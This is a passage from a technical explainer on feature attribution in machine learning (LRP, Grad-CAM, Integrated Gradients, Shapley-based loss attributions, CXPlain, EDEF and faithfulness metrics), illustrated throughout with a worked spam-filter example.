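Here x_i is the output of neuron i, w_ij is its weight in neuron j of the next layer, b_j is a constant called the bias, and R_j is the relevance of neuron j. A common version adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* applies LRP to walking patterns, starting from the output after removing any final softmax, so the target score is a logit.

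LRP divides the score itself, whereas DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients divide a change in the score. The spam message's log-odds of 4 are the sum of 3 from "free", 2 from "winner" and -1 from the bias. Versions of LRP that leave the bias out of the denominator divide the whole 4 between the words, giving "free" 2.4 and "winner" 1.6. This satisfies the conservation principle described in *What is relevant in a text document?*, under which the relevances in every layer add up to the class's score. But each word's relevance then includes a share of the bias, which contributes to the score even when neither word is present.

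### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies slopes to a late layer of an image network instead of to the pixels. Such a layer consists of channels, each of which is a coarse grid showing where the network has detected some pattern. If A_k(u, v) is the activation of channel k at position (u, v), then

w_k = average over all positions of ∂z_c/∂A_k(u, v)

map(u, v) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(u, v))

Here z_c is the class's logit, as before. The software enlarges the finished map to the size of the image.

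Grad-CAM mixes sensitivity with contribution because it multiplies an average slope by an activation, and it does not guarantee completeness for the pixels. The averaging can lose a contribution. Suppose a channel has two positions, with activations of 2 and 0 and slopes of 1 and -1. The average slope is zero, so the channel adds nothing to the map. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own slope, which would give the first position 2. Grad-CAM also discards negative totals, and enlarging the map spreads each value over many pixels without calculating how each pixel affected the score.

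Guided backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, which makes its maps sharper. Some users multiply these maps by a Grad-CAM map. Shrikumar and colleagues object that guided backpropagation can miss features that lower the score. Its maps also barely change when researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers, so a sharp map may reveal little about the model.

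### When do the methods agree?

For a linear model with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input all give each feature its weight times its value. LRP does too if it assigns the bias its own share of the relevance instead of spreading that share over the features. A linear model's gradient is the same at every input, so it doesn't matter where a method measures it.

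The methods also agree for the logits of a network that has no biases and whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, max(0, z). Doubling the input of such a network doubles the output of every neuron, including the logit. The logit's gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so Gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and satisfies completeness. Sarpong and Commey's comparison table overlooks this case and lists Gradient × input as complete only for linear models. The methods no longer agree after a softmax is added, because doubling the input does not double a probability.

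Ancona and colleagues explain these relationships by rewriting three of the methods as ordinary backward passes that use different slopes at each nonlinear function f. Here z is the input to f, and z' is the input to f when the network runs on the baseline.

| Method | Slope used at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f'(z) | Input |
| LRP with the ε-rule | f(z) / z | Input |
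| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (f(z) - f(z')) / (z - z') | Input minus baseline |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the true slope, so LRP matches gradient × input even if the network has biases. If there are no biases and the baseline is zero, z' is zero throughout the network, so DeepLIFT gives the same attributions too.

The methods give different attributions with other activation functions. A sigmoid returns 0.5 when its input is zero, so f(z)/z is about 50 when z is 0.01, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that, with sigmoids, LRP concentrated its attributions on a few features and did not produce meaningful maps.

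In their experiments, DeepLIFT usually gave attributions close to those of Integrated Gradients, especially for simple models, but it failed in networks that multiply neurons together. Their example is max(0, x1 - 1) × max(0, x2). At (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 1, but DeepLIFT as they formulate it attributes 1 to each input, for a total of 2. Integrated Gradients attributes 0.75 to x1 and 0.25 to x2, which sum to the output.

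Gradient methods can agree with each other but disagree with other methods. The function min(x1, x2) is a ReLU network without biases, because it equals x1 - max(0, x1 - x2). At (1, 3), all four gradient methods for contributions assign the full output of 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. Shapley values assign one half to each input, and occlusion assigns 1 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the first two answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the first answer misleading because a minimum depends on both inputs, and they added a second rule to DeepLIFT that brings its results closer to the Shapley values.

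### What does zero mean?

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether attributions survive a harmless change in how the data are encoded. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancelled the shift by changing the biases in its first layer:

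new bias = old bias - Σ_i w_i m_i

where m_i is the amount added to pixel i, here -1. The two networks have the same weights, outputs and slopes for every digit, so Kindermans and colleagues argue that their heatmaps should also match.

| Method | Same heatmap for both networks? |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes |
| Gradient × input | No |
| LRP | No |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | No |
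| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the darkest pixel value | Yes |

SmoothGrad passed whenever the method it averaged passed, and failed otherwise. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, both versions of Integrated Gradients failed, and the checkerboard appeared in their heatmaps.

The same thing happens in the spam filter if we record an absent word as -1 and a present word as 0. The filter becomes

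log-odds of spam = 4 + 3(free) + 2(winner)

The log-odds of every message stay the same, but gradient × input now assigns zero to both words in the message that contains them, because both features are zero.

These failures are real for gradient × input, which always measures from the number zero. But the two Integrated Gradients heatmaps used different baseline images, because zero meant black in the original encoding and white in the new one. If the baseline shifts with the data, x - x' and the slopes stay the same, and so do the attributions. After the checkerboard shift, the baseline that corresponds to the old black image is the checkerboard itself. In practice, software with a default baseline of zeros will not make this adjustment.

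Even with a fixed encoding, users must choose a baseline to compare the input with. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the original sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A low score is not enough by itself. A tiny, carefully chosen alteration can give a picture of a microscope a score of zero for "elephant", and if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would reflect the alteration.

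With a black baseline, any black pixel equals its baseline value, so Integrated Gradients also gives it zero attribution, even if the model recognised the object by its black parts. Averaging the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data reduces the dependence on any single baseline. The averaged attributions sum to the score at the input minus the average score of those baselines.

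### What happens on another path?

Integrated Gradients changes all the features together, but completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the input. The choice of path affects how the total is divided among the features, but not the total itself. In the spam filter, we could instead add one word at a time, as the Shapley value does.

| Path from the empty message | "free" | "winner" |
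|---|---|---|
| "free" first, then "winner" | 0.612 | 0.101 |
| "winner" first, then "free" | 0.251 | 0.462 |
| Average of these two paths (Shapley value) | 0.431 | 0.282 |
| Both together (Integrated Gradients) | 0.428 | 0.285 |

Each row adds up to 0.713. The straight line runs through inputs that no real message could produce, such as one with 40% of each word, while the one-word-at-a-time paths pass only through real messages. For images, changing one pixel at a time can be worse than following the straight line, because it combines pixels from the photograph with pixels from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such combinations produce artefacts. But the straight line can also leave the region covered by the training data, and the slopes outside that region reflect little that the model learned.

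Sarpong and Commey describe two alternatives. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Guided Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients to choose its path, to avoid regions that add noise. This method can treat two interchangeable features differently.

### Do the axioms settle the choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to justify the straight line from general principles. They state that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom when these are applied to the model itself. They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. But they acknowledge that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can satisfy all of these conditions too.

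Researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the argument by proving that, for each of four sets of axioms, Integrated Gradients is the only method in a specified class that satisfies the set. One set consists of linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity. Sarpong and Commey accept these results as support for Integrated Gradients, but note that each result depends on the class of methods considered.

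In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) examine how far completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom determine attributions. If a score depends on only one feature, the dummy axiom assigns zero to the others, and completeness assigns that feature the entire change in the score. By linearity, a score that is a sum of one-feature terms therefore has only one possible attribution. For the spam filter's log-odds, every method that satisfies the three axioms gives 3 and 2. The probability is not such a sum, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can both satisfy the axioms and still give different attributions.

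For smooth models whose features range from 0 to 1, they prove that the attributions differ from the slopes multiplied by x - x' by at most

L × d × M / 2

where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L limits how strongly the attributions can respond to a change in the model's outputs. They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive, because they push every method towards gradient × input.

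That conclusion is convincing for nearly linear models but weaker for curved ones. For the spam filter's probability, the bound is at least 1.77, more than twice the total change of 0.713, so it rules out very little. It also does not cover Integrated Gradients, because L has no finite value with rapid ripples like the sine wave that Srinivas and Fleuret added to a loss.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeping only linearity and building attributions from very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of such functions, so a rule for attributing one box extends to the whole model. Several existing methods follow from different rules. With two features, one natural rule gives

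a_1 = ∫ F(x1, y) dy

a_2 = ∫ F(y, x2) dy

where y runs from 0 to 1. Each attribution is the average score with one feature fixed and the other free to vary. For the spam message, treating the features as continuous, "free" gets 0.946 and "winner" gets 0.902. These are average probabilities of spam, so they have no reason to add up to 0.713, and they measure neither sensitivity nor contribution.

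## When is the explained quantity the loss?

Logits, log-odds and probabilities describe the model's output, so we can explain them without knowing the true label. The loss compares that output with the true label, so explaining it shows whether each feature made the output more or less accurate. A word that raises the probability of spam reduces the loss if the message is spam and increases it if the message is legitimate, though its effect on the probability is the same in both cases.

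### Dividing the loss of one example

Shapley values can divide the loss just as they divide any other score. The value function is

u(S) = loss with no features known - loss with the features in S known

so a positive attribution means that the feature reduced the loss. For the message with both words, and with missing words set to zero as before, the effects are as follows.

| True label | Order | "free" | "winner" |
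|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | "free" arrives first | 1.186 | 0.109 |
| Spam | "winner" arrives first | 0.295 | 1.000 |
| Spam | Average (Shapley value) | 0.741 | 0.554 |
| Not spam | "free" arrives first | -1.814 | -1.891 |
| Not spam | "winner" arrives first | -2.705 | -1.000 |
| Not spam | Average (Shapley value) | -2.259 | -1.446 |

The filter gives this message a 98.2% probability of being spam whatever its true label. If the message is legitimate, the two words raise the loss from 0.313 to 4.018. The negative values are larger in magnitude because the log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

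The loss is -log p for spam and -log(1 - p) for legitimate mail, and the second minus the first is the log-odds. By linearity, the same relation holds between the loss attributions and the log-odds attributions: 0.741 + 2.259 = 3 for "free", and 0.554 + 1.446 = 2 for "winner". A word's log-odds attribution is therefore how much more the word reduces the loss if the message is spam than if it is legitimate.

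The log-loss option in SHAP's explainer for tree models uses the opposite sign. Its attributions and a starting value add up to the loss, not to the reduction in loss, so a helpful feature gets a negative number. The starting value depends on the label. In the spam filter, the empty message has a loss of 1.313 if it is spam and 0.313 if it is not. For each of the first ten records in SHAP's census tutorial, the attributions plus the starting value for the right label match the loss to within a millionth. SHAP's documentation describes the option as explaining "the natural logarithm of the model loss function", but the tutorial's sums show that it explains the log loss itself.

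Attributions can add up to the correct total without being Shapley values. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced this explainer, TreeExplainer, in *Explainable AI for Trees*. It computes exact Shapley values for a tree model's raw output, but they found no simple way to adjust those values exactly for a nonlinear transformation such as the loss. The loss option therefore uses an approximation similar to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. It compares the input with one background example at a time, converts the raw attributions into units of loss with a single multiplier, and averages the results. For the spam message, the log-odds rise by 5 and the loss falls by 1.295, so the multiplier is 0.259. The resulting attributions are a reduction of 0.777 for "free" and 0.518 for "winner", whereas the exact Shapley values are 0.741 and 0.554.

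Lundberg and colleagues proposed loss attributions for monitoring deployed models. They trained a regression model with a squared-error loss on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, then ran it on the next three years. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a software bug. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the loss attribution for room 6 changed abruptly. An attribution of the prediction could miss such a bug, because the model still responds to each room label as it did before. The same kind of monitoring works for classifiers.

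The attributions also exposed two problems that nobody had planted. One was a temporary fault in the electronic records, which caused a spike in the loss attributed to general anaesthesia. The other involved the feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. The feature reduced the loss at first but later increased it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the relevant procedures took. Loss attributions can therefore find real problems, but these two cases don't show how many false alarms would come from monitoring all 2,185 of the model's features.

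### Dividing the loss over a dataset

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the average loss over a dataset:

u(S) = average loss with no features known - average loss with the features in S known

SAGE is a global method that returns one number per feature for the whole dataset. These numbers add up to the total reduction in average loss. SAGE cannot explain why the filter marked a particular message as spam.

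By linearity, a feature's SAGE value is the average of its loss-based Shapley values for the individual examples. Suppose we test the filter on ten messages that all contain both words, and eight are spam. If we keep the empty message as the baseline, "free" gets (8 × 0.741 - 2 × 2.259) / 10 = 0.141, and "winner" gets 0.154. "Winner" now ranks higher, although "free" has the larger log-odds attribution in all ten messages. The filter gives each message a 98.2% probability of being spam, but only 80% of them are, and "free" contributes more to this overconfidence than "winner" does.

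Many analysts summarise a dataset by averaging the absolute SHAP values of the predictions. For these ten messages, the averages would be 3 and 2 on the log-odds scale whatever the labels were. They measure how much the features move the output, even if they move it away from the correct label.

SAGE's value function also requires a way to remove features. Covert and colleagues define the function with conditional averages. If the model returns the true class probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, u(S) is then the mutual information between the label and the features in S, which is how much those features reduce uncertainty about the label. No SAGE value can be negative in this case. But as with other conditional Shapley values, a feature that the model never uses can have a nonzero SAGE value. In practice, Covert and colleagues' algorithm uses interventional averages instead, so its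 estimate of u(S) may differ from the mutual information.

"Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures" tests SAGE by retraining models on several thousand subsets of features from each of five datasets. It measures how well the summed importance of a subset's features predicts the retrained model's performance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, ranging from 0.487 for handwritten digits to 0.994 for bank marketing. A simpler permutation test, which shuffles one feature at a time and records the increase in loss, had correlations within about 0.003 of SAGE's on every dataset. Retraining tests how much information the features contain, which is not quite the same as how much the original model relied on them.

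SAGE can also detect corrupted data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month in the bank records by one, the month's SAGE value fell well below its value on clean data. Computing SAGE values directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining every example separately and averaging the results.

### Learning to predict shares of the loss

Both methods need labels for the examples they explain. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) uses labels only to train a second model, which then explains new predictions without them. The name is short for "causal explanations", where "causal" refers to the effect that removing a feature from the original model's input has on that model's error.

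CXPlain first computes the model's loss with and without each feature, then takes the difference and divides it by the sum of all the differences:

Δ_i = loss without feature i - loss with every feature

ω_i = Δ_i / Σ_j Δ_j

The user chooses how to remove a feature. The differences are occlusion scores for the loss, and the ω_i are meant to be shares between 0 and 1. For the spam message, they are as follows.

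| True label | Word removed | Loss without the word | Loss with both words | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | "free" | 0.313 | 0.018 | 0.295 | 0.73 |
| Spam | "winner" | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.109 | 0.27 |
| Not spam | "free" | 1.313 | 4.018 | -2.705 | 0.59 |
| Not spam | "winner" | 2.127 | 4.018 | -1.891 | 0.41 |

If the message is not spam, both words made the filter less accurate, so both differences and their sum are negative. Dividing each difference by the sum therefore gives a positive share. The shares of 0.59 and 0.41 look like evidence that the words helped, and the user cannot tell that both did harm.

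Differences with mixed signs cause a worse problem. If one feature reduces the loss by 0.3 and another increases it by 0.2, the formula gives shares of 3 and -2. If the first feature reduces the loss by only 0.2 and the second increases it by 0.3, the helpful feature gets -2 and the harmful one gets 3. The shares lie between 0 and 1 only if all the nonzero differences have the same sign.

The second model takes the same input as the original classifier and predicts a share â_i for each feature. In Schwab and Karlen's experiments it is a neural network that ends with a softmax, so its predicted shares are always positive and add up to 1. Training minimises

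(1/N) Σ_examples Σ_i ω_i log(ω_i / â_i)

where N is the number of training examples. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero when the prediction is perfect. If the second model predicted 0.60 and 0.40 for the spam message instead of 0.73 and 0.27, the divergence would be 0.037. The formula breaks down for negative shares because they have no logarithm.

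For each training example, computing the target shares takes one run of the original model with all the features present and one more for each feature removed. The second model can then explain a new prediction in a single run, and according to the CXPlain documentation, this step requires no label. Schwab and Karlen point out that if labels are available, a user can skip the second model and use the shares directly.

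Since the second model does not receive the label of a new message, its output is the same for all messages with the same words. The objective is smallest when that output is the average of the target shares. For the ten messages with both words, eight of them spam, the best output is 0.70 for "free" and 0.30 for "winner". CXPlain therefore estimates the average shares for inputs of this kind. Even with a better normalisation, it could not show which of the classifier's ten predictions were wrong.

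Schwab and Karlen measure uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw N examples at random from the training set, allowing repeats, and train a second model on them. They repeat this M times and take each feature's median share as its attribution. Their 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the M shares.

They checked these intervals on 100 images of handwritten digits by comparing each interval's width with the error in that pixel's rank. Wider intervals tended to accompany larger errors. Widths computed from five models tracked the errors significantly better than random widths did, and widths from a hundred models did better still. The intervals show how much the explanation depends on the choice of training examples, but they cannot reveal the sign problem, because all the models learn from shares computed with the same formula.

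### CXPlain's results in 2019

Schwab and Karlen compared CXPlain with other methods on two image classifiers. One distinguished 8s from 3s in the MNIST digits with 99.85% accuracy, and the other gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73% accuracy. They used 100 test images for each classifier and divided every image into 196 square regions. For each method, they masked the most important 10% of pixels in the digits and 30% in the photographs, then measured the fall in the log-odds.

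On the digits, the best version of CXPlain performed about as well as DeepSHAP, a method for neural networks that combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. That version used a U-net, a network designed to label the parts of an image, and did significantly better than a version with a plain network. On the photographs, CXPlain significantly outperformed LIME, the best of its competitors. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did relatively poorly on both tasks. CXPlain was also much faster than LIME and SHAP, which each used 10,000 altered copies per image, although it first had to train its second model. This took five to nine minutes, not counting the time to compute the target shares.

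CXPlain learned from changes in the loss, but this test measured changes in the log-odds. The mismatch need not affect how features rank for a single input. The loss always rises when the log-odds of the true class fall, so if we remove features one at a time, the feature whose removal lowers those log-odds most also raises the loss most.

The order reverses if the log-odds refer to a class other than the true one. For a legitimate message, the changes in the log-odds of spam are still 3 and 2, but the loss differences are -2.705 and -1.891. CXPlain's normalisation restores the original order here because it divides by a negative number. This case was rare in the experiments because both classifiers were very accurate. The rankings can also differ when a method averages over several removals or several inputs, as in the SAGE example, because equal changes in log-odds can produce very different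 changes in loss.

Two other features of the comparison matter more. CXPlain trained on the effects of masking regions, and the test also measured those effects, so it had an advantage over methods designed to measure something else. Schwab and Karlen also converted all attributions to absolute values to put them on a common scale. If they used those values to choose which pixels to mask, a method that correctly marked a region as strong evidence against the class would have lost points when masking that region raised the log-odds.

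### Exact decompositions of the loss

Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Model Fit*, divides the reduction in log loss without using Shapley values. The method, called Euler Decomposition of Explained Fit (EDEF), applies the straight-line integral from Integrated Gradients to the loss and averages the result over a dataset:

C_i = -average of [ (x_i - x'_i) ∫ ∂loss/∂x_i dα ]

As before, x' is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line. The minus sign makes a contribution positive when the feature reduces the loss. Tree models have no useful slopes because their outputs change in jumps, so EDEF credits each jump in the loss to the feature whose threshold the line crosses.

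The decomposition is exact in that the contributions add up to the difference in average loss between the baseline and the inputs, but the individual contributions aren't unique. For the ten messages with both words, the average loss falls by 0.295 from its value at the empty message. EDEF assigns 0.177 of this to "free" and 0.118 to "winner", whereas the Shapley values are 0.141 and 0.154, so which word contributes more depends on the method.

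Hentschel also derives standard errors from the variation between examples. In the ten messages, the contribution of "free" is 0.777 for each spam message and -2.223 for each legitimate one. The standard error of the average is 0.40, more than twice the average itself, so ten messages are too few to tell whether "free" helps. The standard errors treat the model as fixed, so they leave out uncertainty from training it. Hentschel presents them as unique among methods that attribute a model's performance, but Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, list SPVIM, an earlier Shapley method that also supports statistical inference.

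Hentschel used census data to show that attributions of loss and prediction can diverge. EDEF and SHAP at first ranked the features of a logistic regression similarly, with a correlation of 0.86. Hentschel then flipped some of the test labels at random, leaving the model unchanged. The correlation fell by about half when 9% of the labels were flipped and to zero at 17%. SHAP's explanations of the predictions don't use the labels, so the change came entirely from EDEF. The result shows that a ranking of influence on predictions can be a poor guide to which features make a model accurate, but not that either method is inaccurate.

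On the original labels, EDEF's rank correlation with SAGE was between 0.84 and 0.96 for the four classifiers Hentschel tested. Hentschel attributes the differences partly to SAGE's use of counterfactual inputs, which did not occur in the data, and says that EDEF evaluates the model only at real inputs. But EDEF's straight line, like that of Integrated Gradients, also passes through inputs that never occurred. Some of the disagreement may also be sampling error, because SAGE was run on a sample of only 1,000 people to save time.

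Exact Shapley values are easier to compute for squared error than for log loss. Jiang and colleagues do this for boosted trees, which make predictions by adding up the outputs of many small trees. If m is the prediction and y the true value, then

(y - m)² = y² - 2ym + m²

The first term is the same for every set of features, so the method only has to compute the Shapley values of m and m², which it can do from the tree structure without sampling. Log loss has no expansion of this kind, and a boosted classifier usually sums its trees' outputs in log-odds, not probabilities. The method therefore explains how well a regression model fits, not the log loss of a typical classifier.

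Other exact decompositions divide the loss by source instead of by feature. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits a classifier's expected log loss into miscalibration, information lost when the model reduces the features to a score, and uncertainty that would remain even with full use of the features. Suppose the true rate of spam among messages with both words is 80%. The filter's average loss on them is 0.818, of which 0.318 comes from predicting 98.2% instead of 80%. The other 0.500 is uncertainty that these two words cannot remove. No information is lost here because all the messages have the same features.

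## How is faithfulness to a target measured?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves for a given input. People can find an explanation convincing even when it isn't faithful. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, compared attributions both with passages that people marked as evidence and with the model's own behaviour. For a classifier of film reviews, attention weights, which the network uses to combine information from different words, matched the marked passages better than LIME did. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.187 on average, while deleting those that attention ranked highest lowered it by 0.129.

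Tests of faithfulness therefore change the input and record how the model responds. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They disagree partly because the tests check different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts eight common measures into three groups by what they check: whether attributions predict changes in the model's score, whether removing the top features lowers it, or whether keeping those features preserves it.

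### Do the attributions predict changes in the score?

If the attributions for "free" and "winner" are 3 and 2, we can read them as a prediction. Removing "free" should lower the score by 3, removing "winner" should lower it by 2, and removing both should lower it by 5. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error of such predictions:

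infidelity = average over I of [ Σ_i I_i φ_i - (F(x) - F(x - I)) ]²

φ_i is the attribution of feature i, F is the target score, and I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the user chooses. The sum is the predicted drop in the score, and F(x) - F(x - I) is the actual drop. Lower values are better, and zero means every prediction was exact. In the formula, φ_i is an effect per unit of change. Integrated Gradients already multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so its attributions must first be divided by that distance. In the spam filter the distance is 1, so the division changes nothing.

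Suppose the test removes "free", "winner" or both, each with probability one third. On the log-odds scale, the attributions 3 and 2 have an infidelity of 0. On the probability scale, two sensible sets of attributions both have an infidelity above 0.

| Words removed | Actual drop in probability | Drop predicted by Shapley values | Drop predicted by single-removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 0.251 | 0.431 | 0.251 |
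| "winner" | 0.101 | 0.282 | 0.101 |
| Both | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.352 |
| Infidelity | | 0.022 | 0.043 |

The Shapley values are exact when both words are removed, but they overstate the effect of removing either word alone by 0.180. This is because they average a word's effect with and without the other word, whereas the test removes a single word only while the other is present. The single-removal effects are exact for one word at a time but, as with occlusion earlier, their sum falls 0.361 short when both words are removed. The Shapley values have the lower total squared error because squaring penalises one large error more than two errors half its size.

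No attributions could reach zero here, because the two words' effects on the probability don't add up. The best possible pair is 0.371 and 0.222, with an infidelity of 0.014. Yeh and colleagues derive the best attributions for any distribution of changes, and their result is equivalent to the ordinary least-squares formula:

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[ I × (F(x) - F(x - I)) ]

where E is an average over the chosen changes and I is a column of numbers, one per feature. Minimising infidelity therefore amounts to fitting a linear surrogate that has to match the model exactly at the original input.

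As with other surrogates, the result depends on which inputs we use for the fit. Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods are each optimal for a different choice of changes to the input.

| Changes used in the test | Attributions with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| All features move to the baseline together | Any that satisfy completeness |
| One feature changes by a tiny amount | Plain gradient |
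| One feature at a time becomes zero | Occlusion |
| Sets of features become zero, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values |

If the test always removed both words together, attributions of 0.713 for "free" and 0 for "winner" would score perfectly. The choice of changes can therefore determine which method scores best, so a low infidelity means little unless the researcher reports and justifies that choice. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

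Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of an error:

faithfulness correlation = corr over sets S of size n of ( Σ_{i in S} φ_i , F(x) - F(x with S at the baseline) )

A high correlation means that removing sets with larger total attributions tends to cause larger drops. Bhatt and colleagues estimate it from a random sample of sets. Unlike infidelity, the correlation does not depend on the scale of the attributions. Doubling the log-odds attributions to 6 and 4 raises infidelity from 0 to 12.7 but leaves the correlation unchanged. This makes the correlation suitable for methods whose attributions have no clear units, but it cannot confirm that an attribution of 3 corresponds to a drop of 3.

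The sets must be the same size because removing more features often causes a larger drop, regardless of which features they are. If we gave both words an attribution of 1 and pooled all three removals from the spam filter, the correlation with the drops in log-odds would be 0.94, even though these attributions don't distinguish the words. With sets of one word, the filter has only two sets to compare, so any attributions that rank "free" above "winner" get a correlation of 1. The measure is informative only with more features.

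### Does removing the top features lower the score?

Many users look only at which features come first. Tests in this group ignore the sizes of the attributions and check whether the model depends on the leading features. DeYoung and colleagues call a selected set of words a rationale, R, and define

comprehensiveness = p(x) - p(x without R)

where p is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input. A high value is better. A negative value means that the model became more confident without the rationale.

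To apply this to attributions, DeYoung and colleagues take the k highest-ranked words as the rationale, where k is the average length of the passages people marked in that dataset. To avoid relying on one length, they also average the drop over several: no words, then the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. This average is a version of the area over the perturbation curve, a measure other researchers had developed for image heatmaps.

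The deletion test in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) removes pixels from most to least important, plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed, and computes the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. In the spam filter, removing "free" and then "winner" takes the probability from 0.982 to 0.731 to 0.269, which gives an area of 0.678. The opposite order gives 0.753. The test uses only the order of the attributions, so attributions of 3 and 2 get the same result as 100 and 1.

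The prediction gap on important features, which Shanklin and colleagues also analyse, adds random noise to the top features instead of deleting them. It averages the absolute change in probability, so a rise counts as much as a fall. A method could therefore score well by ranking first a feature that strongly lowers the probability of the class, whereas comprehensiveness would penalise that ranking.

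Shrikumar and colleagues designed a test for explanations of why a model chose one class over another. They tried to turn one handwritten digit into a different one, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the new digit from its attribution for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels or 20% of the image, and measured the change in

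log(p_o / p_t) = z_o - z_t

where o is the original class and t is the new one. DeepLIFT with its second rule, the one that brings it closer to Shapley values, did best on 1,000 test images. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input. Because the pixel ranking came from a difference between two classes' attributions, the test measured the same contrast that the ranking was meant to explain.

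### Does keeping the top features preserve the score?

The opposite test keeps only the rationale and removes everything else:

sufficiency = p(x) - p(R alone)

Despite the name, a low value is better, because the rationale alone then gives nearly the same probability as the full input. Similarly, the prediction gap on unimportant features adds noise to every feature outside the top group, and the probability should barely change.

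Petsiuk and colleagues' insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels from most to least important. A good ranking makes the probability rise early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. They used blurring because a patch restored to a plain canvas can create misleading evidence, as when an oval patch might look like a balloon. In their deletion test, they set pixels to a constant value instead, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

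The table compares the two possible rankings of the spam filter's words, with the top word as the rationale.

| Word ranked first | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 0.251 | 0.101 | 0.678 | 0.753 |
| "winner" | 0.101 | 0.251 | 0.753 | 0.678 |

All four measures rank "free" higher. They have to give the same ranking when there are only two words, because keeping one word is the same as removing the other. The rankings can differ for longer messages. If a message contains five words and any one of them is enough to bring the filter's predicted probability to 1, a single word is a perfectly sufficient rationale but has a comprehensiveness of zero. The length of the rationale also has to be fixed in advance, because a rationale that contains the whole message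 always has a sufficiency of zero.

In DeYoung and colleagues' results, comprehensiveness and sufficiency gave conflicting results for attention weights on one dataset, where the model read two sentences and decided whether the first supported or contradicted the second. Attention weights did slightly better than a random ranking on comprehensiveness, 0.105 against 0.081, but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better, 0.583 against 0.487. A researcher who reported only one measure could conclude that attention was better or worse than chance, depending on the measure. LIME beat the random ranking on both, with 0.437 for comprehensiveness and 0.389 for sufficiency.

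### Why can measures disagree?

Shanklin and colleagues describe each measure as a combination of three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the test runs the model. The assessment turns the model's response to each input into a number, or a pair of numbers, that reflects how well the explanation did. The aggregation combines the results. In the table, higher is better for every assessment.

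| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input with random changes | Minus the squared error of the predicted drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input with a random set of n features at the baseline | Actual drop, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Drop in the score | None, as there is one comparison |
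| Deletion area | Input without the top features, for growing sets | Minus the remaining score | Weighted average |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | Minus the drop in the score | None, as there is one comparison |
| Insertion area | Blurred input with the top features restored, for growing sets | Score | Weighted average |

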